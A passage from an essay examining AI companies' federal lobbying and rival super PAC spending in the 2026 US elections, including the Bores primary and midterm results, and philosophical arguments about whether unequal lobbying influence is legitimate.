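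The claim doesn't extend to issues that only one side notices, where business often gets what it wants and citizen groups mostly don't. Half of all issues together attract less than 3 percent of the lobbying, so a typical clause is probably more likely to escape opposition than readers would guess from a typical headline.

Lobbies that cancel each other out also don't necessarily bring policy to the right place. In the Grossman-Helpman model, two equally strong lobbies returned the deadline for reporting AI incidents to 5 days, which was best for everyone combined. Across the 98 issues, however, two strong opposing sides often left policy where it was. If the existing deadline were 9 days because developers had once lobbied unopposed, two equally strong lobbies today might well leave it at 9.

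The advantage of defending existing policy can help or hurt AI developers. There were few laws specific to AI when the fights over them began, so developers that opposed new rules, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with SB 1047, usually had an easier task than developers that asked for them. Developers that want Congress to preempt state AI laws have the harder task, because those laws already exist and Congress has to act to override them.

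Opposing lobbies can also cancel out each other's effect on a result while still changing the people they lobby. Bombardini and Trebbi cite research finding that left-wing and right-wing super PACs largely offset each other in elections, with a slight advantage for Republicans. But a candidate who expects an attack from one rich group needs money from another to respond, so both candidates may end up more dependent on donors than if neither group had spent anything. The same risk applies to the rival AI-funded super PACs of 2026.

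The same sum could therefore have very different effects depending on where a developer spent it. Another million dollars on either side of a bill as widely contested as SB 1047 might have changed nothing. But a developer that spent a million dollars lobbying on how a long federal bill defines a reportable incident might be the only organisation doing so.

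## AI companies' lobbying and election spending, 2023 to 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying. That was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the news division of POGO, a government watchdog. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, so their monthly spending in 2026 has been well over twice what it was in 2024 and 2025.

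The increase doesn't necessarily mean more influence. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of which aim to reduce its harms. A company affected by more bills may have to spend more just to make its case on each one.

Older technology companies still have much larger lobbying operations. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Earlier in the year, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, more than one for every two members of Congress. Thirty of them worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

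Anthropic, which has supported several safety laws, spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, so these totals include more than pressure against regulation, though critics often treat them as a measure of it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is an exaggeration.

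### Small sums for large companies

If Anthropic keeps up its pace from the first half of the year, it will spend about $7 million on federal lobbying in 2026. This is 0.1 percent of the $7 billion in annualised revenue that its chief executive reported in late 2025. It must be a smaller share of the company's 2026 revenue, because the industry has grown so fast. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the election-law group Campaign Legal Center, puts the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, over $100 billion in 2026.

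In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that advocates AI safeguards. That is more than five times what it would spend on federal lobbying in a year, so its lobbying reports leave out most of what it pays to influence AI policy.

Public First Action is also an exception to the usual picture of poor advocacy groups facing rich companies. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is more than twice what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying in two and a half years. But a quarter of the money came from Anthropic, so the total is weak evidence of what advocates could raise without a developer's help.

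Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in the European Union, up from €113 million in 2023. The figure includes companies whose main concern is advertising or online shopping, and no one can separate the AI part from the rest.

### What bundled forms conceal

American lobbying reports have the same problem. An organisation reports one total for the quarter and a list of subjects, without dividing the money among them. Readers therefore can't tell how much of Meta's $5.9 million went to lobbying on AI and how much to other matters, such as children's safety on social media.

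*Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, gives the example of a lobbying disclosure form covering the $60,000 Microsoft paid a Washington firm called West Front Strategies in the last quarter of 2024. One entry on the form covered AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law on websites' liability for what users post. Other entries covered antitrust and two patent bills. Readers can find out that one of the firm's three lobbyists had worked for the former Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell and another for Democrats in Congress, but not which offices the lobbyists contacted or how much of their work for Microsoft concerned AI.

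Searching many forms at once doesn't solve this. The word "safety" may refer to children online or to AI systems that escape human control, and a company like Microsoft lobbies on both. When cainhillier searched the filings for federal preemption of state laws, nearly all results from before mid-2025 were about banks and other financial institutions. Researchers will overstate spending on AI if they add up every filing that mentions it and understate it if they drop the ambiguous ones.

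The totals can show that AI companies' lobbying is growing. But because the reports also rarely show which side a company took, the totals can't show whether the companies' efforts offset each other, which premise 3 depends on.

### The two super PAC networks

Election spending is easier to sort by side. The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting friendly candidates of both parties and opposing politicians it thought were holding AI back, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws. Its two main affiliates are Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

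Public First appeared a few months later to counter it. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs. One is bipartisan, and the other two each support candidates of one party.

Leading the Future's best-known donors are individuals, including OpenAI's president, while Anthropic's $40 million is company money. That difference matters, though reporters often describe the contest as one between OpenAI and Anthropic. When it announced the second half of the money, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the group receiving it could not spend either donation on helping or defeating candidates at any level of government.

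| Donor | Whose money it is | Recipient | Can it pay for election campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors' own | Leading the Future, $25 million each | Yes |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | An executive's household | Leading the Future, among its largest donors | Yes |
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action, $40 million | No |
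| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | An executive's own | Public First's super PAC, $1 million | Yes |
| Anthropic's employees | Staff members' own | AnthroPAC, up to $5,000 each a year | Yes, as gifts to candidates |
| Meta | The company's | Its own super PACs | Yes |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports Amodei's gift, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) covers the staff committee. Meta's super PACs, described in Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future*, are the clearest case of a developer putting its own money into elections.

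The objection that shareholders never agreed to a company's politics applies to Meta and Anthropic, but not to Brockman or Amodei, who were spending their own money. The difference probably matters less to a voter who can't afford to give a super PAC even a thousand dollars.

Anthropic's condition does limit election spending, and many observers had overlooked it. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* concluded that supporters of stronger safeguards might have less influence in the midterms than people had thought. But the restricted money can still help the election campaign indirectly. Under tax law, a non-profit like Public First Action may not make election campaigning its primary activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean that campaigning must stay below half of total spending. Spending the restricted money on other work therefore raises the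 amount the group can spend on elections from other donations.

Suppose such a group had $40 million from donors who set no conditions. It could spend just under $20 million of that on elections. If a company then gave $40 million for public education only, the group's budget would double, and it could spend nearly all of the other donors' $40 million on elections. Public First Action may have to stay well below half, so these figures are upper limits. Even so, a company's donation for educational work can let the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

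### The complaint about Delaware companies

On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about Leading the Future's affiliates with the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces campaign finance law. The center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains that Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its disbursements, over $6.4 million, to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission had reported paying 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

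Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, a few weeks before the advertising began, and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center alleges that they were shells and that established firms made the advertisements and sent the messages. Federal law requires a committee to name any such firm it pays through a shell.

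The amount Leading the Future had sent through new Delaware corporations grew to more than $30 million by late October, according to an investigation by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The super PACs had named their donors, but the complaint concerns who received the money. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that the firms may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation, or to avoid upsetting politicians who expect consultants to serve only one party. If so, the arrangement would have protected the network from a form of public pressure, because consultants who fear losing other clients might refuse the work if it were public.

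### The primary in New York's 12th District

The two networks fought directly over Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running in the Democratic primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its top target. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by mid-February 2026 a super PAC in Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had put in $450,000 to support him.

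The networks ultimately spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. That was 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Other counts are higher. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $27 million by including other super PACs that favour AI safety. In both breakdowns, Bores's supporters spent roughly twice as much as Leading the Future.

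Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the network did not get a friendlier member of Congress. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Asked about the result, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto did not claim credit for Bores's defeat, but said it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

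The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin had an interest in saying this, because his group campaigns for AI safety laws. A little-known candidate can also gain support as a campaign goes on, and $15 million or more in friendly advertising would normally help. But the result gives no sign that the $8 million spent against Bores decided the race.

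Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Lasher may vote the same way Bores would have, but Bores wrote a state AI law and built his campaign on it, so he would probably have spent more time on the next AI law. Few members of Congress have that much interest in the subject.

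### November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Many accounts of the AI industry's role in the elections use a total of $250 million, which combines spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that total to crypto. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, as cited by Stan.

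Counting crypto and AI spending together gives a misleading picture of what AI groups spent. The day after the election, White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups had spent more than $64 million of that losing total on one race, the Ohio Senate election, where they failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

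By late October, AI groups had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash. The table lists the called races where White reports at least $500,000 from AI groups. A dash means White mentions no crypto money in the race.

| Race | AI money | How that side did in November | Crypto money on the same side |
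|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's network | Lost | – |
| Colorado 8th District | $1.6 million for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) or against Gabe Evans (Republican), from groups that favour AI regulation | Won | – |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost | $810,000 |
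| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First's network | Lost | More than $200,000 |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost | – |
| North Carolina 1st District | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (Republican), from Guardrails Alliance | Won | – |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout in her primary, from Leading the Future | Lost | – |

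South Carolina accounts for more than half of the AI money on the losing side. Stan puts it somewhat higher, at $4.8 million. The winner, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her opponent "Data Center Darline" and used the AI industry's support as an argument against her.

Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, also spent smaller sums on losing Senate candidates in Iowa and Kansas. In Nebraska, Public First's network spent $263,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, who won his primary. Crypto groups spent about fifty times as much on that race, so his win can hardly be credited to AI money.

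Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, and the $81,000 of AI money spent on the other side can't have had much effect on the result. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had supported them. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the networks' advertising works, and somewhat better evidence that it can't overcome a national swing.

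### How much voters cared about AI

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) blamed the industry's unpopularity more directly. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. The significance of that figure depends on how many House Republicans were boosters to begin with. If 80 percent were, we would expect 12 of any 15 to be boosters, even if all 15 lost because of food prices. Newsweek also found that Republicans were much more favourable to data centres than Democrats were, so Republican losses would look like losses for data centres whatever caused them.

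The local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted directly on the subject. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures on the same day. A Gallup survey in May had found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their own area.

People can oppose a nearby data centre without having a view on how the government should regulate AI models. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A senator may well lose votes for supporting data centres in a town that doesn't want them, but probably won't for giving AI developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an accident.

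Both networks could see the results as good news. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had reason to celebrate Colorado, but it gave less attention to its own losing candidate in Alabama. Voters angry about data centres were also not necessarily voting for its safety proposals. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many industry insiders were convinced voters had not repudiated the industry.

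In July, Leading the Future told Axios that its aim was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). By that standard, an ally who wins a safe seat counts as much as one who wins a close race. But in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did the rival money balance out?

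The 2026 elections give premise 3 some of its best support. Leading the Future's money provoked an organised response, as the pluralists would have predicted. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June alone, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against super PACs that attacked supporters of regulation. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state laws.

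Some candidates who defied the industry also won. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state Senate, and won his contest on the day Bores lost. After the spring primaries, Leading the Future held back from close races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge it did so because it had realised how unpopular AI had become. If they are right, public opinion limited the group's spending in those races before anyone voted.

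But most of the rivals' money came from the same industry. Leading the Future's network had raised over $140 million by April, and Public First Action had raised at least $100 million by late July, including $40 million from Anthropic. Roughly three-quarters of the combined $240 million came from AI companies, their executives and their investors. The true share could be higher, since a non-profit generally doesn't have to name its donors, and some of Public First Action's other supporters may work in AI. People who object to data centres, or who want payment for the use of their writing, had no network of comparable size. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 in North Carolina.

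The Campaign Legal Center goes further and argues that the industry's money drowns out the public's concerns. The data centre votes are evidence against this, at least on issues that voters notice. The argument is more persuasive about which questions candidates discuss. Two networks that disagree about safety testing can make it the main AI issue in a campaign, while both leave out questions on which their donors agree.

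Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Advertising in these races does little to change who sits in Congress, so it is more likely meant to earn the winners' goodwill. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and notes that it also improves a super PAC's win record. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

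AI groups' primary records look impressive partly because AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win, as Kovacevich told Rogelberg. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still waiting for theirs, according to a CNBC analysis republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First Action's candidates had won ten of eleven races. These records are almost no evidence of whether the money won votes, and they don't show whether the winners felt they owed the groups anything.

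The effect on legislators who have not yet proposed anything is harder to measure. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that the industry would attack politicians who regulated AI without consulting it, and Public First's was that Public First would support them. A state legislator who watched the Bores race might conclude that an AI bill could bring $8 million in attacks, or that it could bring $15 million in help. The prospect of help offsets some of the fear, but only for legislators whose bills Public First likes.

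Legislators' fear of election spending also depends on the threat remaining believable. In 2024 crypto groups took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat, and the head of the exchange Coinbase boasted that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career. Two years later Brown won a Senate seat despite $64 million spent against him, which gave legislators a reason to worry less. The AI networks have not suffered such a clear defeat. Bores lost, and a cautious legislator may remember his loss but forget that Lasher had been the favourite and held similar views.

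### Legislation after the midterms

The members elected in November 2026 take their seats in January 2027, so by early December the results could have affected AI legislation only by changing what the outgoing Congress expected to happen next. Democrats will then be able to open investigations and decide which bills come to a vote, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

A divided government may leave federal law unchanged. Rogelberg judged in June that a slow Congress would suit Leading the Future and a patchwork of state laws would suit Anthropic. But a slow Congress also tends to preserve the patchwork, because state laws stay in force until Congress overrides them. Leading the Future could therefore avoid new federal restrictions and still fail to get the national framework it was founded to promote.

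Neither network's election spending measures how much its backers are doing to shape the details of bills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia increased their federal lobbying by 23 percent in the same months that AI super PACs were avoiding close races. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company that finds its advertisements are unpopular still has good reason to pay for lobbying meetings, which voters don't see.

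## Whether unequal influence makes lobbying illegitimate, even for a good cause

Suppose AI companies believe what they tell officials, their lobbies cancel each other out, and Congress passes the same law it would have passed without lobbying. A citizen could still object that the companies had a real chance to shape the law and she didn't. She is appealing to political equality, meaning an equal opportunity for every citizen to influence collective decisions. Her complaint is about that opportunity rather than the result, so she can make it even if she accepts all four premises of the common defence of AI companies' lobbying.

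### Why citizens might have a claim to equal influence

A society can divide money among its members, but they all have to live under the same laws. If some citizens want AI companies to report incidents within 72 hours and others want to allow 15 days, the society has to choose one deadline. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues, in *Political Equality* and in later books, that justice requires treating people's interests as equally important. When people disagree about a rule they must share, he thinks the way to do this is to give each of them an equal say.

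Christiano argues against letting the wisest people decide, because even well-meaning people tend to confuse their own interests with everyone's. Those left out therefore have good reason to fear that the others have overlooked them. He concludes that a government must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, which he calls public equality. Mladenović explains in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice* (2015) that Christiano bases both democracy's authority and the limits of that authority on public equality.

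Christiano thinks people need more than an equal vote, because they also need the means to work out what they want, find allies and reach officials. He wants citizens to have "equal resources to influence decisions regarding the collective properties of society". A company with fifty lobbyists has more of these resources than an ordinary citizen. In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital* (2010), he adds that commitment to democracy requires private companies to cooperate with a democratic government in pursuing its aims. A developer that punished a state's legislators by threatening to leave would violate this requirement, even if it never paid a lobbyist.

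The claim is that people should have an equal opportunity to influence policy, so someone who could write to her senator but prefers to go fishing has no complaint. No one seems to mind, either, when a person has more influence because she gives better reasons. The objection is to influence that comes from wealth. In practice, good reasons and wealth are hard to separate, since a developer's briefing may be persuasive because it is right, and the developer may have been able to give it only because it could pay twenty people to prepare it.

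### Fair procedures without equal influence

The political theorist Charles Beitz denies that a fair procedure has to give people equal influence. In a 1989 book, he proposed asking whether anyone living under a procedure could reasonably refuse its terms. He holds that people have an interest in recognition as equals, in equitable treatment, and in what he calls deliberative responsibility, roughly, that public debate should be open and well informed.

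A legislative hearing might give an engineer who has investigated AI accidents three hours and every other witness three minutes. The other witnesses could accept this because they also want legislators to understand accidents. But they could reasonably object if the committee sold the three hours to the highest bidder.

In *Political Quality*, the philosopher David Estlund (2000) goes further and argues that equal influence can make decisions worse. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence, but nobody would choose laws that way. Estlund compares a debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty with one in which each side gets two minutes. The audience would probably learn more from the longer, unequal debate. He thinks a society should accept some inequality if it can make influence equal only by keeping everyone nearly silent.

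He does not defend every inequality, because people with much more influence than others will often tilt the system in their own favour, sometimes without noticing, and this makes decisions worse. He also rules out giving anyone extra influence for being wiser, because reasonable people could reject any test of wisdom.

Estlund measures political input in money for simplicity, which makes his argument seem to support lobbying more than it does. An engineer's extra ten minutes may contain a new argument, while the hundredth showing of an advertisement costs as much as the first and adds no new argument.

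Beitz's test depends on the alternatives, because it is hard to reasonably refuse an arrangement if every other one is worse. Van Boven (2015), in *Ethical Lobbying, an Oxymoron?*, a Utrecht University thesis, applied the test to lobbying in The Hague, Brussels and Washington. Van Boven concluded that people can reasonably object to lobbying, but that no better alternative was available in the foreseeable future.

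Beitz and Estlund seem right that citizens can accept unequal influence when it makes officials better informed. But neither view supports influence that a company has only because it is rich, so the citizen's objection still applies to that kind of influence.

### Parvin's case against lobbying organisations

Phil Parvin, in a chapter of *Wealth and Power* (2023), edited by Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, thinks the common complaint that nobody elected the lobbyists misses the problem. Democracies deliberately give power to unelected judges and central bankers. He also grants that lobbying follows from freedom of speech and association, and that politicians need experts because they can't master every subject.

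Parvin's complaint is about who does the lobbying. In 2015, American business groups spent 34 times as much on lobbying as trade unions and public interest groups combined. Egalitarians object that this blocks laws that would help poorer people. Libertarians object that companies use the state to gain subsidies and keep out competitors. He observes that both object to companies turning wealth into political power.

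He also makes a less familiar charge, which he calls norm capture. He argues that over decades, lobbies for the wealthy have changed what citizens regard as normal or possible, so that policies that suit business seem like common sense and the alternatives seem extreme. He doesn't claim that they planned this. If he is right, lobbies can turn the public for or against a policy before anyone has proposed a bill.

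Norm capture is difficult to test, because people can favour business for many reasons unrelated to lobbyists. It doesn't seem to have gone far with AI. Voters who rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026 had evidently not adopted the industry's view. But most of those voters could imagine life without a data centre nearby. They might find it harder to question an assumption that both sides of the industry share, such as the idea that someone will build more powerful AI whatever the public wants.

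### Whether good results are enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* distinguishes justifications of democracy that depend on its results from those that depend on values in the method itself. Someone who cares only about results can tell the citizen that her smaller share of influence doesn't matter if a developer's lobbying produces a better law.

This is persuasive when a lot is at stake, so a claim to equal influence can't be absolute. If lobbying for a testing rule could prevent an accident that would kill a thousand people, it would be strange to tell a company to keep quiet for the sake of equality.

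The appeal to a good cause is less persuasive as a defence of a whole system of unequal influence. Every company thinks its own proposals are good, and a legislature can't adopt a rule that gives extra influence only to companies that are right. John Stuart Mill faced a similar difficulty when he proposed extra votes for educated people. The encyclopedia describes the objection that any test of expertise will probably select people from similar backgrounds who share the same biases. Wealth is an even worse basis for selection, since nobody claims it is a test of expertise.

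Results also tend to depend on who has influence. After African Americans regained the vote in 1965, they secured many more benefits from government. Someone who cares only about results therefore has reason to want influence spread widely, even if a particular lobby sometimes does good.

### Lobbying in support of a good policy

Campaigners often ask companies to use their influence for good. InfluenceMap's *Responsible Climate Lobbying* (2025) urges companies to lobby for policies that support their plans to cut emissions in line with global climate goals, because other companies are lobbying to weaken or delay such policies. On this view, the problem is that too many lobbyists work for the wrong side.

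Garcia-Gibson (2024), in *Influence match*, disagrees. Using climate policy as his example, he argues as follows:

1. Companies that use disproportionate power to obstruct policy violate most people's claims to equal influence.
2. Other companies use disproportionate power to support the policy, and in many cases this does not cancel out the obstruction.
3. Even when supportive lobbying makes influence more equal, it violates people's claims.
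4. It also violates them when it gives people a more equal chance of getting the policies they prefer, and when it helps enforce the claims of people inside the supportive company.

*Conclusion:* supportive lobbying violates claims to equal influence too.

Christiano would readily accept **premise 1**. Beitz and Estlund's answer would depend on whether the obstructing company had told officials anything useful. They would probably accept the premise for a company that relied on threats or on the number of its advertisements.

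Premise 2 fits the available figures. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) reports that companies spent on average $277,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $185,000 lobbying for it. Even if each dollar had the same effect, a third of the money spent against climate policy would not have been offset. Companies on opposite sides may also lobby on different clauses, and a subsidy won by a solar company does not restore an emissions limit that an oil company weakened.

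**Premise 3** is the surprising one. To test it, suppose 1,000 citizens each have one unit of influence, and 600 of them want a safety rule for AI. Two companies have 500 units each. One opposes the rule and the other supports it, and the rule passes if it has more units behind it than against it. Estlund defines a person's influence as their share of the total, which gives these results:

| Which companies lobby | Units for and against | Result | Each citizen's share | Largest share |
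|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 to 400 | Passes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Opponent only | 600 to 900 | Fails | 0.067% | 33% |
| Both | 1,100 to 900 | Passes | 0.05% | 25% |

When the supportive company joins in, influence becomes more equal in one sense, because no company has a third of it any more. But each citizen's share falls again, each company still has 500 times as much influence as any citizen, and the supportive company could reverse the result by withdrawing. By these measures, Garcia-Gibson's premise is correct.

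It looks weaker if influence means the chance of changing the result. The two companies each add 500 units, on opposite sides, so the citizens' votes decide the result as they would if neither company existed. It is also hard to find a citizen who has lost anything she had a right to. The 600 get the rule they wanted, and the 400 who lose had been winning only because a company had helped them.

A remaining complaint, which bears on **premise 4**, is that the 600 depend on a company's goodwill, much as subjects depend on a kind king's. Serlin and You, in *Lobbying and Democracy*, find that lobbying, on average, makes American legislators vote slightly more in line with opinion in their districts. This counts in lobbying's favor if we judge it by its results. But in the example, the rule matches majority opinion only while the company supports it. If the company changes its mind next year,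 the 600 will lose again.

The claims of the supportive company's own employees don't do much to justify its influence either. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 citizens work there. The opponent has reduced their influence along with everyone else's, and they may try to get it back. But their fair share is 50 units, and the company uses 500. The company's executives also decide what it says, rather than its staff.

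So supportive lobbying still gives citizens a complaint, though "violates" may be too strong a word when two opposing lobbies are exactly matched. The complaint is more serious when they aren't, or when a company uses access gained in one dispute to get something else. Legislators grateful for a developer's help with a safety bill may also take its calls about copyright, an issue on which the developer and its rival want the same thing.

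### Leaving the field to a rival

A developer that funds advocacy for stricter AI rules, as Anthropic does, has a good reply to Garcia-Gibson. If it stayed silent while its rivals' executives and investors funded the opposing side, citizens would still have unequal influence, as in the middle row of the table, where one company has a third of the influence and the majority loses. Parvin describes the same pressure when he writes that "lobbying begets lobbying", since companies that would rather stay out feel compelled to join once others benefit.

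This could be meant as a justification, which would show that the developer acted rightly. It could be an excuse, which admits that the act was wrong but denies that the developer deserves blame. Or it could be a claim that the developer is choosing the lesser wrong, because every option open to it wrongs someone.

It doesn't work well as an excuse. We excuse people who act in ignorance or panic, or under a threat they could hardly resist. A company that plans a $40 million donation with its lawyers over several months is in none of these situations, although a small company facing ruin from a rival's bill might come closer.

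A developer can justify its lobbying as a way to offset a rival's if it really has that effect. The rival would have to be lobbying already or be certain to start. The developer would have to spend no more than it needed to restore the balance, and lobby only on the disputed issue. If it could get the same result by helping citizens speak for themselves, it should do that instead.

Anthropic's donations meet some of these conditions. Leading the Future came first, and Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections. But Public First's side outspent Leading the Future in the Bores race, and Anthropic's donations may have freed other donors' money for such campaigns. Anthropic's private draft bill is harder still to defend as a reply to a rival, because it proposed the company's own rules, including preemption of some state laws.

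The developer's opponent can also use this defence, since Leading the Future may itself have been a response to Anthropic. If one side's $40 million justifies the other side spending $50 million, that will soon justify the first side spending $60 million. At each step both sides can truthfully say that they were only responding, and citizens' share of influence shrinks.

"The lesser wrong" therefore seems the best description of most real cases, including Anthropic's. Unlike a full justification, it leaves the company with obligations. A driver who swerves through a fence to avoid a child has done the right thing, but she still owes the owner for the fence. A developer that outspends citizens to stop a rival should publish what it asks for, support limits that would bind both companies, and stop lobbying if its rival does. If it opposed such limits, we could reasonably doubt that it regretted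 having to lobby.

### Opponents of regulation and wealthy donors

A developer that lobbies against AI rules has to pass the same test. It may say, sometimes correctly, that safety groups with tens of millions of dollars are pressing for a bad law and that somebody has to answer them. But blocking a change is usually easier than getting one, so the developer may be able to restore the balance with much less money than its opponents spend. If it matches their spending, it may tip the balance well in its own favor.

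What the public wants also matters. A company that blocks a rule most citizens want, or gets one passed that most citizens oppose, has more influence than they do and also denies them the result they would have chosen. Neither favouring nor opposing regulation entitles a developer to a larger share of influence.

Wealthy people who fund AI safety groups differ from companies in that they are citizens, spend their own money, and don't need shareholders' consent. Some have no financial interest in the outcome, though the distinction isn't always clear. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded AI safety groups and also led an early investment round in Anthropic. These differences don't answer the objection from equality, because a funder's generosity doesn't give more influence to a citizen who can't pay for fifty researchers.

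Donors have a stronger defence when one side has no lobby. Future victims of AI accidents can't organise, so a donor who pays for research on such accidents gives officials arguments they would otherwise not hear. Estlund's reasoning favours such funding even if it makes influence less equal.

But those victims did not choose the donor and can't dismiss her. Union members can vote out a leader who misrepresents them, while a safety group that loses touch with the people it speaks for may face no consequences as long as its donor is satisfied. The defence also works much better for research that anyone can check than for a super PAC's advertisements, which add pressure more than arguments.

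### What remedies would repair

If Beitz is right, the current system is defensible only while no better one is feasible. Reformers have proposed several changes that address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Faster disclosure of contacts and positions | Opponents learn of a campaign in time to answer it | Those without staff still can't answer |
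| Public posting of lobbyists' submissions | Anyone can check the argument | Money still pays for more and better arguments |
| Publicly funded advocates | People who can't organise get a voice | Someone has to choose the advocates |
| Donation vouchers | Citizens without spare money can give | Outside spending and lobbying continue |
| Spending limits | The richest lose part of their advantage | Influence that doesn't depend on spending |

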